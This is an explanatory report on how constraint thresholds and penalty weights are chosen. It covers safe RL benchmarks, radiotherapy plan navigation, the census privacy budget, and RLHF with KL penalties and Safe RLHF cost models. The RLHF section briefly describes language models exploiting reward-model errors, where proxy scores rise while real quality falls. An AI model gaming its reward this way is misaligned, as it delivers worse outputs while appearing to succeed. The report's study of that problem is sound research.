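### Missed limits and unlucky runs

In 18 of the 48 combinations of task, limit and method, the average cost was above the limit. Some were only slightly over, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25, but on PointGoal1 all three methods exceeded the limit of 25, and the damped method reached 30.84. A designer who wants to know how the limit affects the reward should plot the reward against the measured cost. If she plots it against the limit, she may think that allowing more cost barely changes the reward, when in fact the method didn't use the cost it was allowed. This could easily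 happen with the fixed weights on PointCircle1.

Differences between seeds can be larger than the effect the designer is looking for. With a limit of 400, the HalfCheetah agents with a fixed weight had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so a run one standard deviation above the average would have a cost of 712. On Ant, the average reward was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, which suggests that a few runs failed badly. Spoor and colleagues point out that a method can satisfy the limit on average while individual runs violate it, and ask whether people should therefore train with stricter limits.

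The limit can also decide which method looks best. In six of the eight tasks, the method with the highest reward among those that met the limit changed between the first limit and the second. No method met the second limit in PointGoal1, and Walker2d was the only task where the same method won at both limits. Many of these differences are within the variation between seeds, but a researcher who tested only one limit could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

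Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at several limits, at least one on a steep stretch and one on a flatter one:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20 and 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15 and 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50 and 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

The researchers chose these limits to compare algorithms, so the numbers don't reflect how much harm would be acceptable. They tried only 10 on PointPush1 and 400 on the running tasks, and did not try Safety Gym's limit of 25.

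### A drone with a rising price

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) studies a simulated drone that has to fly to a height of one metre. At the start of each flight, a program picks one of six controllers based on the drone's position and load. The fast controllers track the target better than the slow ones but overshoot it more. The program minimises the tracking error while keeping the average overshoot within a budget.

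They first worked out which budgets can be met and still affect the choice of controller. If the program always picks the controller with the least expected overshoot, the average overshoot is 0.44 cm, so no budget below that can be met. If it ignores overshoot, the average is about 2.0 cm, so any budget above that has no effect. Tightening the budget from 2 to 0.5 cm raised the lowest achievable loss by a factor of 2.5, from 0.116 to 0.292, and the multiplier by a factor of 55, from 0.11 to 6.04.

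The multiplier cannot be in units of loss per centimetre. It was 1.16 at the main budget of 1.75 cm, so tightening the budget to 0.5 cm would have raised the loss by at least 1.45, but even tightening it from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the loss by only 0.176. The program rescales costs to lie between 0 and 1, and the settings that Pandit and colleagues report imply that one unit is roughly 20 cm. On that estimate, the multiplier was equivalent to about 0.005 per centimetre at a budget of 2 cm and 0.3 at 0.5 cm. A designer who used the rate at 2 cm to predict the effect of tightening the budget to 0.5 cm would have expected the loss to rise by about 0.008, when the actual rise was more than 20 times as large.

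The multiplier was a much better guide in their other test, a simulated building where the program picks one of eight thermostat schedules each day. The loss is energy use, and the budget limits discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours outside a comfortable temperature range. Tightening the budget from 10 to 2 kelvin-hours a day raised the multiplier only from 0.31 to 0.34. The trade-off curve is therefore almost straight between those budgets, and the multiplier at 10 would have predicted the loss at 2 quite well.

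Spoor and colleagues scale the cost's influence on the policy by a factor β, so that reward and cost have equal influence when the multiplier λ is 1. The effective weight on cost is therefore λβ, which can change during training even if λ stays fixed, because β changes as the agent learns. This scaling makes it easier to use the same range of λ values on every task, but a designer needs to know both λ and β to tell how heavily the policy weighs cost.

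### Weights with a cliff

The outcome can also change abruptly as a penalty weight is adjusted. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports on agents that have to remove patterns of cells from a grid without disturbing others. With penalty weights below about 0.35, the exact value made little difference to reward or safety. Above that, the reward collapsed, and at slightly higher weights the side effects fell to almost nothing because the agents stopped attempting the task. No weight in between gave both high reward and few side effects.

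A measurement at a weight of 0.2 would have shown almost no sensitivity to the weight. In a second task, creating patterns, every agent in the sweep had a worse combined score for reward, speed and side effects than an agent that did nothing. In a third task, finding an exit, larger weights reduced the side effects, but the agents never reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns instead of the fragile ones. Changing the weight could not fix that, because the agents had not learned to tell the two kinds apart.

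### Limits set as a share of unconstrained cost

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, set a separate limit for each robot. In six running tasks where the cost is the robot's speed, they trained an agent without a constraint for a million time steps and set the limit at 50% of its cost. The limits ranged from about 20 for a humanoid robot to 152 for HalfCheetah. Their algorithm also kept approximately to limits set at 25% and 75%.

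A limit set at half the unconstrained cost is unlikely to be slack, and it adapts to how each robot measures cost. But the 50% point can fall on a steep or flat part of the reward curve. The robot with the smooth curve has 25 collisions without a limit and keeps 71% of its reward at half that number. PointGoal1 agents would probably lose more of theirs.

The limit also depends on how unsafe the unconstrained agent is. If a new motor lets the hospital robot drive faster and it collides twice as often when unconstrained, the rule allows twice as many collisions, even though each one does as much harm as before. So although the rule is reasonable for comparing algorithms, it is a poor way to protect patients.

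### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose visitors in a crowded building bump into the robot twice per 1,000 trips no matter what it does, and the designer sets a limit of 1. The robot then exceeds the limit in every round, so the Lagrangian method never stops raising the penalty weight. Deliveries count for less and less, until the robot earns almost no reward while still breaking the limit.

A growing multiplier is normal early in training. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) uses a minimum reward as the constraint. The agent cannot reach that minimum before it has learned the task, so the multiplier grows until the agent reaches it. If the multiplier keeps growing after the cost has stopped falling, the limit may be impossible to meet.

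A high multiplier could also mean that the training algorithm has failed to find a policy that exists. The designer can tell the two explanations apart if she already has a safe fallback. Suppose an older robot has one collision per 1,000 trips and earns 20 points, no robot can earn more than 100, and the limit is four collisions. If λ is the number of points lost per collision avoided at the limit, tightening the limit from four collisions to one must lower the best possible score by at least 3λ. The older robot already earns 20 points with one collision, so the score cannot fall by more than 80, and λ is at most about 27. If the multiplier stays far above 27, the limit is not the cause. Pandit and colleagues use the same reasoning to cap their multiplier at twice the largest value that could be required.

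A cap on the multiplier that is too low can hide a violated constraint. In the building example, the multiplier needed to be 0.31. When Pandit and colleagues capped it at 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, against a budget of 10. The loss looked excellent because the program was ignoring comfort. In effect, the cap turned the constraint into a fixed weight of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues found that removing their cap reduced performance by only 0.3% on average, so a generous cap seems safer.

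Some methods behave more sensibly when a limit is impossible to meet. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) cites proofs that in convex problems, the augmented Lagrangian method converges to the solution of the "closest feasible problem", which shifts the constraints by the smallest amount that lets them all be met. What counts as smallest depends on the units. Suppose the hospital wants at least 350 trips a week and at most one collision, which none of the five driving styles achieves. Slow driving falls 50 trips short, and moderate driving has one collision too many. Since 1 is less than 50, moderate driving is closer. If the designer counts trips in hundreds, slow driving is only 0.5 short, so it is closer.

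The paper's own method lets the designer rank the constraints instead. It satisfies the most important ones and then violates the others as little as possible. If she ranks collisions first, the robot drives slowly, whichever units she uses. The evidence so far is theory for convex problems and a toy experiment.

### Relaxing a limit at a stated price

Resilient constrained learning, the method by Hounie and colleagues that loosens a limit in return for a penalty, also handles limits that can't be met. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes a problem where this might be needed, in which a forecaster must keep its error below a cap at each future time step. It is hard to judge in advance whether all the caps can be met, because that depends on the model, the data and the training algorithm.

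*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* derives u = λ/β when the penalty for loosening the limit by u is (β/2)u². The program updates the weight λ as before, but compares the cost with d + u instead of d. As λ grows, the limit loosens until the robot can meet it, and λ then stops growing.

In the crowded building, suppose the best reward for c collisions is 20√(c − 2), since the first two collisions gain nothing. With an initial limit of 1 and β = 5, the method settles at λ = 10 and u = 2, so the robot has three collisions and earns 20 points. At that point, the marginal reward and the marginal penalty are both 10 points per collision. With β = 50, the limit rises only to about 2.04, barely above the feasible minimum of 2, and the reward falls to about 4 points.

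*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the idea to training language models with a separate constraint for each training example, so that the penalty can account for how many constraints the model violates and by how much. As β grows without bound, the designer is left with the original problem again, which may be impossible to solve, as in the crowded building.

Choosing β means stating how bad it is to exceed the limit. With β = 5, the penalty for the next collision is 5 points when the robot is one over the limit and 10 when it is two over. This rising penalty makes sense if the limit was a rough guess. *Resilient Control* (2020) addresses a different case, disruptions so extreme that a system can keep operating only if its requirements change. But if the law sets the limit at one collision, a robot with three is illegal whatever β was. The relaxation then only shows how far the design is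 from complying, and the hospital should keep visitors out of the robot's way or not use it there.

### A short sensitivity check

A designer can check how much her threshold matters without a full weight sweep:

1. Train one set of robots on reward alone and another to minimise cost alone. A limit above the first set's cost is slack, and one below the second set's cost is probably impossible.
2. Train at the chosen limit with several seeds and record the multiplier. It should level off above zero and below its cap.
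3. Convert the multiplier into reward per unit of cost, undoing any rescaling, and use it to judge small changes.
4. Retrain at half and double the limit, or at the lowest and highest limits that anyone involved has seriously proposed.
5. Plot the reward against the measured cost for every run, and compare the differences between limits with those between seeds.

With five seeds per setting, this takes 25 runs. Each run took Spoor and colleagues 23 processor-core hours, so the total is about 575 core-hours, 1% of what their study used. Three limits can still miss a cliff or a stretch like Hopper's, so she should add limits in between if the results at half and double the limit are far from what the price predicts.

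If the rewards at the limit and at half the limit overlap across seeds, she can adopt the stricter limit and lose little or no reward. The robot with the smooth curve earns about 28, 40 and 57 points at limits of 2, 4 and 8 collisions. The exact number matters a great deal for this robot, so she needs better evidence about how much harm a collision does before she chooses a limit.

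## How can seeing the achievable trade-offs help a designer choose?

A designer who sets a threshold or a weight in advance has to guess what results it will produce. If she sees the trade-off curve first, she can compare results the robot can achieve, such as 360 trips with two collisions and 390 trips with three, and then use the threshold or weight that corresponds to the result she prefers. Doctors who plan radiotherapy work this way, and the US Census Bureau did something similar when it decided how much privacy to give up for accurate statistics.

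### Building a curve to choose from

The simplest methods train a separate robot for each point on the trade-off curve, varying either the penalty weights or the constraint thresholds. Varying the weights misses any points where the curve bends inward. Varying the thresholds with a Lagrangian method also shows, at each point, the rate at which loosening the threshold would improve the main objective. But either way, the designer gets only a handful of robots, with no options in between.

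She could instead train a single policy that takes the threshold as an extra input, which she can adjust after training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* for five simulated tasks in which a robot runs or circles within boundaries. They collected training data at only three thresholds, 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy at 13 thresholds from 10 to 70.

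Their program first learns to predict the reward and cost that follow each action at any threshold. It models each prediction as a combination of two lists of numbers, one that depends on the situation and the action, and one that depends only on the threshold. If the second list changes smoothly with the threshold, the program can fill in the values for thresholds between 20, 40 and 60. It then solves a small convex problem at each of many thresholds to find the best probabilities for the available actions, and trains the policy to imitate the solutions.

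The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. One feeds the threshold into an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm. The other trains separate policies at 20, 40 and 60 and blends the actions of the two nearest. These are the average amounts by which the cost exceeded the threshold, counting zero whenever it stayed below:

| Task | Yao and colleagues' method | Threshold as a plain input | Blended policies |
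|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

On Ant-Run, blending was the safer method and earned only 5% less reward. Yao and colleagues also tested blending with six training thresholds instead of three, but left Ant-Run out of that comparison. Blending still exceeded the limits by 12.49 on average, while their own method exceeded them by 0.69.

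They prove a bound on the violation at thresholds the policy has not trained on, and this bound shrinks as the number of training thresholds grows. The proof relies on their assumptions about the two lists. Their method also needs more computation than an ordinary Lagrangian one. A designer could use such a policy to explore different thresholds, but she should test it again at the threshold she picks, because the violation there can be large even when the average is small.

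Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, also change the threshold during training. Their method alternates between raising the reward at a given cost and lowering the cost at a given reward until it reaches a threshold the designer has already chosen. It therefore helps with training but not with choosing the threshold.

### Starting from a wish

With a curve in front of her, the designer still has to pick a point. Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference point method, which dates from around 1980, lets her begin with a wish, even an impossible one. Suppose she would like 380 trips a week with one collision. None of the five driving styles manages that, so the program looks for the one that comes closest. For each style, it works out how far the trips and the collisions fall short of the wish, divides each shortfall by the range on offer (200 trips and four collisions),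 and takes the larger of the two:

| Driving | Shortfall in trips | Shortfall in collisions | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| Slow | 0.40 | none | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brisk | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fast | none | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The program proposes moderate driving. If the designer finds two collisions too many, she can change her wish to 350 trips without collisions, and the program then proposes slow driving. After a few rounds, she knows what is possible and roughly what she wants.

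With Simon's aspiration levels, the designer stops at the first option that is good enough. The reference point method looks for a better option when her wish is too modest. If she asks for 300 trips and three collisions, it compares how far each style beats the wish and proposes moderate driving, which is better on both counts. It can also reach points inside a dent. However, dividing each measure by its range affects how much that measure counts, as a weight would. If she removed fast driving from the list, the ranges would change, and the proposal might too.

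### Looking for a bend

Some designers look for a bend, where the curve turns from steep to flat. They choose it because allowing more collisions than at that point gains little, while allowing fewer loses a lot. The choice depends on how they define a bend, although the method seems to spare them from judging how bad a collision is.

From crawling to fast driving, the number of trips gained per extra collision falls from 100 to 60, then 30, then 10. The largest absolute drop is from 100 to 60, which puts the bend at slow driving. If the designer ignores the end of the curve, the largest relative drop is from 30 to 10, which puts the bend at brisk driving.

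A common way to find the bend in a smooth curve is to draw a straight line between its two ends and pick the point farthest from it. For the robot that earns 20√c points with c collisions per 1,000 trips, the bend is at 6.25 collisions if the plot runs from 0 to 25, but at 4 if the plot stops at 16. The bend is always where the score gained per additional collision equals the average slope of the plotted curve, which has nothing to do with how harmful a collision is.

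A sharp bend is still useful to a designer who has only a rough idea of the harm, because a wide range of weights leads to the same point.

### Asking whether the price is worth paying

Haimes and Hall proposed the surrogate worth trade-off method in 1974 for planning water resources. An analyst optimises under different thresholds to find several points on the curve, and notes the multiplier at each. The analyst then asks the decision-maker to rate whether the exchange at each point is worth making, from −10 (certainly not) to 10 (certainly). The chosen point is the one rated zero.

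For the robot with the smooth curve, the interview might go like this, with invented answers:

| Collisions per 1,000 trips | Points lost by avoiding one more | Is it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 |

The designer settles on a threshold of 4. At each point on the curve, she only has to judge whether reducing collisions further would mean giving up too much, so she doesn't need to put a value on a collision. In Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off questions, the analyst proposes hypothetical exchange rates until he finds the one that matches her preferences. Here the rates come from the curve, so she considers only trade-offs the robot can achieve.

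Her answers can still depend on the wording. Suppose she would give up at most 4 points to avoid a collision but would demand at least 8 to accept one. At any threshold between about 1.6 and 6.25, one collision trades for between 4 and 8 points, so she would refuse both to tighten the limit and to loosen it. She would therefore want to keep whichever threshold in that range the analyst showed her first. He should ask about exchanges in both directions and start from more than one threshold.

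### Radiotherapy plans

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a machine sends beams into the patient from several directions and varies the intensity across each beam, so that the dose fits the tumour and spares the organs around it. Traditionally, a planner gives a computer weighted dose objectives, looks at the plan it produces, changes the weights and tries again. *Automated IMRT planning with regional optimization using planning scripts* describes this as trial and error, and *Three IMRT advanced planning tools* adds that the outcome depends heavily on the planner's skill. The planner can also stop too early. Hong, Craft and colleagues point out in *MULTICRITERIA OPTIMIZATION IN IMRT TREATMENT PLANNING FOR LOCALLY ADVANCED CANCER* that a plan may meet every constraint and still be worse than it needs to be.

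*Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews an alternative called Pareto surface navigation. The computer first calculates a collection of plans on the trade-off curve (a surface, if there are more than two objectives). The physician then moves through them, seeing how much more radiation reaches one organ when another gets less. The software interpolates between the stored plans, as Bokrantz (2012) describes. This works well because doses add up, so giving half of one plan and half of another delivers the average of their doses.

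Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *IMPROVED PLANNING TIME AND PLAN QUALITY THROUGH MULTICRITERIA OPTIMIZATION FOR INTENSITY-MODULATED RADIOTHERAPY*, compared the two approaches for ten patients, five with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer:

| Average time per patient | Standard planning | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 135 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Physician's involvement | 4.8 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

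In a blind comparison, physicians preferred the navigated plan in all ten cases. The time saving came from the planners' work, while the physicians spent nearly four minutes more per patient, presumably because they now made the trade-off themselves.

The navigated and standard plans differed in more than whether the planner could see the trade-off curve. *New Directions and Clinical Applications of Multicriteria Optimization* (Craft, 2010), an earlier report apparently on the same patients, states that the standard plans were made with a different company's software. The navigated plans all used seven evenly spaced beams and a ready-made template of objectives and constraints, which must have saved time too. The report also states that physicians "almost always preferred" the navigated plans and otherwise found the two equally good, which is slightly weaker than ten out of ten.

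Later results also show faster planning. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports a median of 37.3 minutes of active planning for stomach cancer with multicriteria optimization, against 90.8 with the conventional method. The multicriteria plans spared healthy tissue better, but the dose within the target was slightly less even. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two physicians judging blind rated all nine navigated plans above the approved ones, though the two sets again came from different software.

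Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, let physicians navigate the trade-offs for 12 brain tumour patients and 10 prostate patients. This reduced the planners' time, but blinded reviewers showed no significant preference for the new plans. The result is consistent with the earlier ones, because the original plans also came from multicriteria software. It suggests that whether the physician or the planner chooses matters less once that person can see the trade-offs.

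### The census and its privacy-loss budget

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed population tables without revealing anyone's answers. For the 2020 census, it added random noise to the counts under differential privacy, a framework for measuring how much a publication can reveal about any one person. The measure is ε (epsilon), and the limit on it, called the privacy-loss budget, is a threshold in the sense used here. Replacing one person's record with another can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny extra allowance. A higher budget means less noise and weaker protection.

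An agency would typically fix the privacy-loss budget and then maximise accuracy. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, report that the Bureau's policy committee generally did the reverse, setting a minimum for accuracy and asking for the lowest privacy loss that would meet it. In the hospital, this would mean requiring 350 trips a week and then minimising collisions.

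The Bureau tested its system on data from the 2010 census and published the results, so that users could compare them with the published 2010 figures:

| Release | Budget for people | Budget for housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests, October 2019 to November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Test of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

In the first four tests, many users found the errors unacceptable. *New DAS Phase* explains that the Census Bureau had deliberately held the budget nearly constant, so that any improvement from one test to the next had to come from a better algorithm. In effect, the Bureau improved the trade-off curve before looking for a point on it.

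The Census Bureau then made over 600 trial runs to tune the privacy-loss budget and the other settings. According to its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), the data produced with the April 2021 budget fully met the accuracy criteria for drawing voting districts. The noise changed a county's population by 5 people on average, while ordinary census errors amounted to about 960. The Bureau also released a version with the old budget, so users could compare two points on the trade-off curve.

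Users still asked for more accuracy. Counts for tribal areas had worsened since earlier tests, and users also wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, towns and empty homes. The Census Bureau (2021) announced in June that it had responded by changing the algorithm and raising the budget to 19.61. It refused a request for nearly perfect counts in every census block, the smallest area it reports on, because they would have made effective privacy protection impossible.

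Critics objected to the outcome for several reasons. Associated Press' *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* reports three years of debate, a lawsuit and complaints that the method favoured confidentiality over accurate numbers, although the final settings favoured accuracy more than those used in the tests. *Census TopDown* (2022) calls the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) objects that the framework limits all differences in the published data alike, regardless of which ones matter.

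The value of ε is hard to interpret. For the data on people, e^ε rose from about 55 in the first tests to about 28 million in the final settings. A guarantee that allows a 28-million-fold change in probability excludes very little. This is a worst case, and the Bureau divided the budget among many tables, so the real protection may be much better. But the budget doesn't cover some figures that the Bureau published without noise, such as state populations and the number of homes in each block. Abowd and colleagues warn that no single value of ε sums up the protection.

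### Does showing the price loosen the requirement?

One danger of this approach is that once people see what they could gain from a looser limit, they ask for one. The census looks like a good example, because the budget more than quadrupled between the first tests and the final decision.

Part of that rise was planned, since the Bureau says it deliberately favored privacy in the early tests, with budgets well below what it expected to use in the end. But the April data had already met the accuracy criteria for redistricting, so a committee that wanted the lowest privacy loss for a fixed level of accuracy could have stopped at 12.2. The committee raised the budget to 19.61 because users had examined the data and found further needs, which amounts to raising the accuracy requirement.

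Loosening the limit may well have been right. A tribal government that gets a wrong count suffers a real loss, and nobody knew how large that loss would be before the tests. But users could see the errors in their own tables, while nobody could look up how many more people an attacker would identify at an epsilon of 19.61 than at 12.2. A designer who shows only the gain from loosening a limit should expect people to ask for a looser one. At the hospital, she should describe the collisions as carefully as the trips, including who gets hurt and how badly.

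The hospital gives up the same reward to meet the requirement whether or not anyone has plotted the curve. Seeing the trade-off can also lead people to tighten a limit. A manager who assumed that fast driving was essential may change his mind when he learns that brisk driving avoids a collision a week and loses only 10 trips out of 400.

The designer can reduce the temptation by setting an upper limit before anyone sees the curve. Radiotherapy templates contain constraints as well as objectives, so a physician chooses only among plans that satisfy the constraints. The hospital's safety officer could rule out more than four collisions per 1,000 trips, based on injuries, and let the designer choose any rate from zero to four. If the Census Bureau had announced a firm upper limit on the budget before its first tests, users would have had to compete for shares of it instead of asking for more.

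A ceiling chosen without seeing the trade-offs can be badly wrong, though, and people may later have good reason to move it. It seems sensible to decide in advance which reasons would count. New evidence about the harm of a collision should, but learning that a higher ceiling would earn more should not be enough by itself, since everyone knew when they set the ceiling that raising it would earn something.

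### Errors in the curve

The trade-off curve a designer sees is an estimate. Spoor and colleagues plot theirs with a 95% confidence interval for the average and bars for the standard deviation across ten seeds. If the hospital will train only one robot, it needs the bars, because they indicate how far a single new robot might stray from the average, while the interval indicates only where the average lies.

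A designer who chooses from a noisy curve also tends to pick lucky runs. Suppose 25 robots are equally good, but chance shifts each measured reward with a standard deviation of 5 points. The robot with the highest measured reward will look about 10 points better than it is. The designer should therefore retrain at her chosen setting with new seeds before relying on its figures.

The trade-off rate, meaning the reward gained per extra collision, is even harder to measure than the reward because it depends on the difference between two noisy averages. On the smooth curve, the reward is 40 points at four collisions and 44.7 at five. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, the estimated rate of 4.7 points per collision has an error of about 2.8, which makes it useless for answering Haimes and Hall's questions. Measuring at two and eight collisions gives the same estimate with an error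 of only about 0.5. The rate changes considerably over that wider range, but here averaging over it hardly affects the estimate.

Estimating a trade-off between those measured for two robots is also risky. A blend of two radiotherapy plans is a real plan, but Yao and colleagues' blended drone policies often broke their limits by a wide margin. The line between two measured points may therefore show trade-offs that no available policy can achieve, unless the designer is willing to switch at random between the two measured policies.

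Sometimes the shape of the curve reveals a fault in the algorithm. For a time, increasing the privacy budget within a certain range made the census data less accurate. A true trade-off curve can't slope that way, because an agency that may reveal more is always free to reveal less. Abowd and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. With larger budgets, the optimiser produced more values such as 0.999 that should have been 1. The program rounded each cell separately, and the small changes added up to large errors in the totals. The problem disappeared when the rounding step also took the totals into account. Anyone who had picked a budget from the earlier curve might have chosen a low one because of the rounding fault rather than to protect privacy.

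### Four or more objectives

The designer can view the trade-offs between two objectives as a line, and among three as a surface. With more than three, she can't see all the trade-offs at once, and finding them takes a lot of computation, because the number of training runs multiplies with each added objective, as it did when Roy and colleagues tried combinations of weights. Comparing options also rules out fewer of them, because an option remains if it beats each of the others on at least one objective. In the Amsterdam traffic study, nearly a third of the settings remained.

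Navigation replaces the picture of the trade-offs with a slider for each objective. When the physician improves one objective, the other sliders move to show what she loses. Craft and Monz demonstrated a system with six objectives that could also switch among 100 beam arrangements. It responded in real time because each move required solving only a small linear problem. Retraining a robot after each move would take much longer, so a designer would need a policy with several dials that adjust it without retraining. Yao and colleagues tested their policy with only one dial.

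The surrogate worth method works better with many objectives, because it needs only the trade-off rates at the current point. A single Lagrangian run with five thresholds gives five multipliers, which serve as these rates. Suppose the hospital's robot would gain 5 points of reward from one more permitted collision and 2 points from one more late blood sample. Then, for small changes, avoiding one collision reduces reward as much as avoiding 2.5 late samples. If the designer thinks a collision is worse than 2.5 late samples, she should tighten the limit on collisions and loosen the one on late samples. She then trains again and checks the new rates.

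A designer can also rank the objectives. In prioritized optimization, as Craft's review calls it, the computer optimizes the most important objective first, then holds that result fixed while it optimizes the next. A strict ranking can make a lower objective much worse for a trivial gain in a higher one. Long, Matuszak and colleagues therefore developed a way to identify which trade-offs between ranked criteria deserve a planner's attention, in *Sensitivity analysis for lexicographic ordering in radiation therapy treatment planning* (2012).

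When the objectives matter to different people, choosing a trade-off also means deciding how much each group gets. Census data have hundreds of uses, and the Bureau had to split its privacy budget among them. People who draw voting districts need accurate figures on race in very small areas, while those who estimate the population between censuses need accurate figures on age in whole counties. A larger share for one group left less for the other. The easiest way to satisfy both was to raise the total, but the people whose privacy that total protects had no table of their own to inspect.

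## How are thresholds and weights set when language models are trained?

A language model writes its reply to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers commonly improve the replies through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several replies to the same prompt, and a second neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A developer who also wants to limit a harm needs a threshold or a weight, as the hospital's designer does. The harm in a reply is usually measured by another learned score, whose units mean little to anyone, unlike a count of a robot's collisions.

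### Staying close to the starting model

A language model that trains hard on a reward model may learn to exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the typical remedy, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The measure of drift is the KL divergence. For each reply, the program calculates how many times more probable the reply is under the new model than under the old one, and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new model's replies, in units called nats. A reply that the new model gives 20 times as often as the old one contributes about 3 nats. The model then trains to maximise

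reward − β × KL divergence,

where β (beta) is a weight and drift is the cost.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set this penalty in two ways when they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the starting model's replies. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, each additional nat of drift therefore had to raise the reward by at least 0.1 standard deviations to offset the penalty. They used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

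With a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seeds sometimes ended with quite different amounts of drift, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let the program adjust β:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2.

This changes β by at most 2% per update. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, β never reaches zero, so drift is always penalized. The target was 10 nats for continuing a story in a positive tone and 6 nats for continuing it with vivid description, both in 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the new model as under the old one, and at 6 nats about 400 times.

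In a test with an automatic score for positive tone, letting the model drift further from the original model gave higher scores but less natural text. People judged the continuations only for style, so the KL penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Setting a KL target in nats makes runs comparable, but a designer can't tell from the number whether the text will make sense.

Three years later, OpenAI researchers compared values of β in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) by how highly people rated the resulting replies. Values of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and values around 0.01 and 0.02 gave the best. This weight sweep used human ratings to measure success, so the researchers never had to specify how much reward a nat of drift was worth. Another developer could not safely reuse these values, because the best β depends on the scale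 of the reward.

A single β also gives the penalty the same weight at every token. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes making the penalty stronger where the old model's predictions were confident and weaker where they were uncertain. This version beat the standard penalty when small models were trained to add numbers, a task very different from conversation.

### A limit where the score stops tracking quality

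Developers can also place a limit on the reward model's score itself. This score almost always rises during training, but the quality that people would see rises only for a while and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experimental set-up for studying this decline. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges, and a smaller proxy model is trained on its judgements. The researchers train a language model on the proxy's scores and can score its replies with the gold model at any point.

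Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed setting the threshold at the turning point, the proxy score beyond which quality declines. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model, in which researchers first train several language models to maximise the proxy score without a KL penalty. They plot the gold score against the proxy score, find the turning point for each run, and use the lowest as the threshold. For example, if quality peaked at proxy scores of 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0 in three runs, the threshold would be 2.1. They then train the final model with a Lagrangian method that optimises KL divergence while aiming for this score.

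This threshold has a better justification than most, since going past it makes the replies worse by the developer's own standard. It resembles the saturation point that Ray and colleagues proposed for harms, except that the researchers measured it. But there is no gold model outside an experiment, so a developer would need people to rate replies at many stages of several training runs, and each run would have to continue until quality had visibly fallen.

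### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained approach to harmful replies, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful replies to about half of the test prompts. Annotators ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", they could rank a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless. They agreed with each other in 69% of cases on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for annotators who gave a single overall ranking.

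The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful replies. They then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold.

### Why a learned cost has no zero

If the cost model learned only from rankings, no threshold would mean anything. Such a model estimates the probability that people find reply A more harmful than reply B as

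1 / (1 + e^−(cost of A − cost of B)).

Costs of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do costs of 102 and 101, or −8 and −9. All three pairs fit the rankings equally well, but a threshold of zero would reject both replies in the first two cases and accept both in the third. Annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, so the model could even add a different constant to the costs for each prompt without changing the fit.

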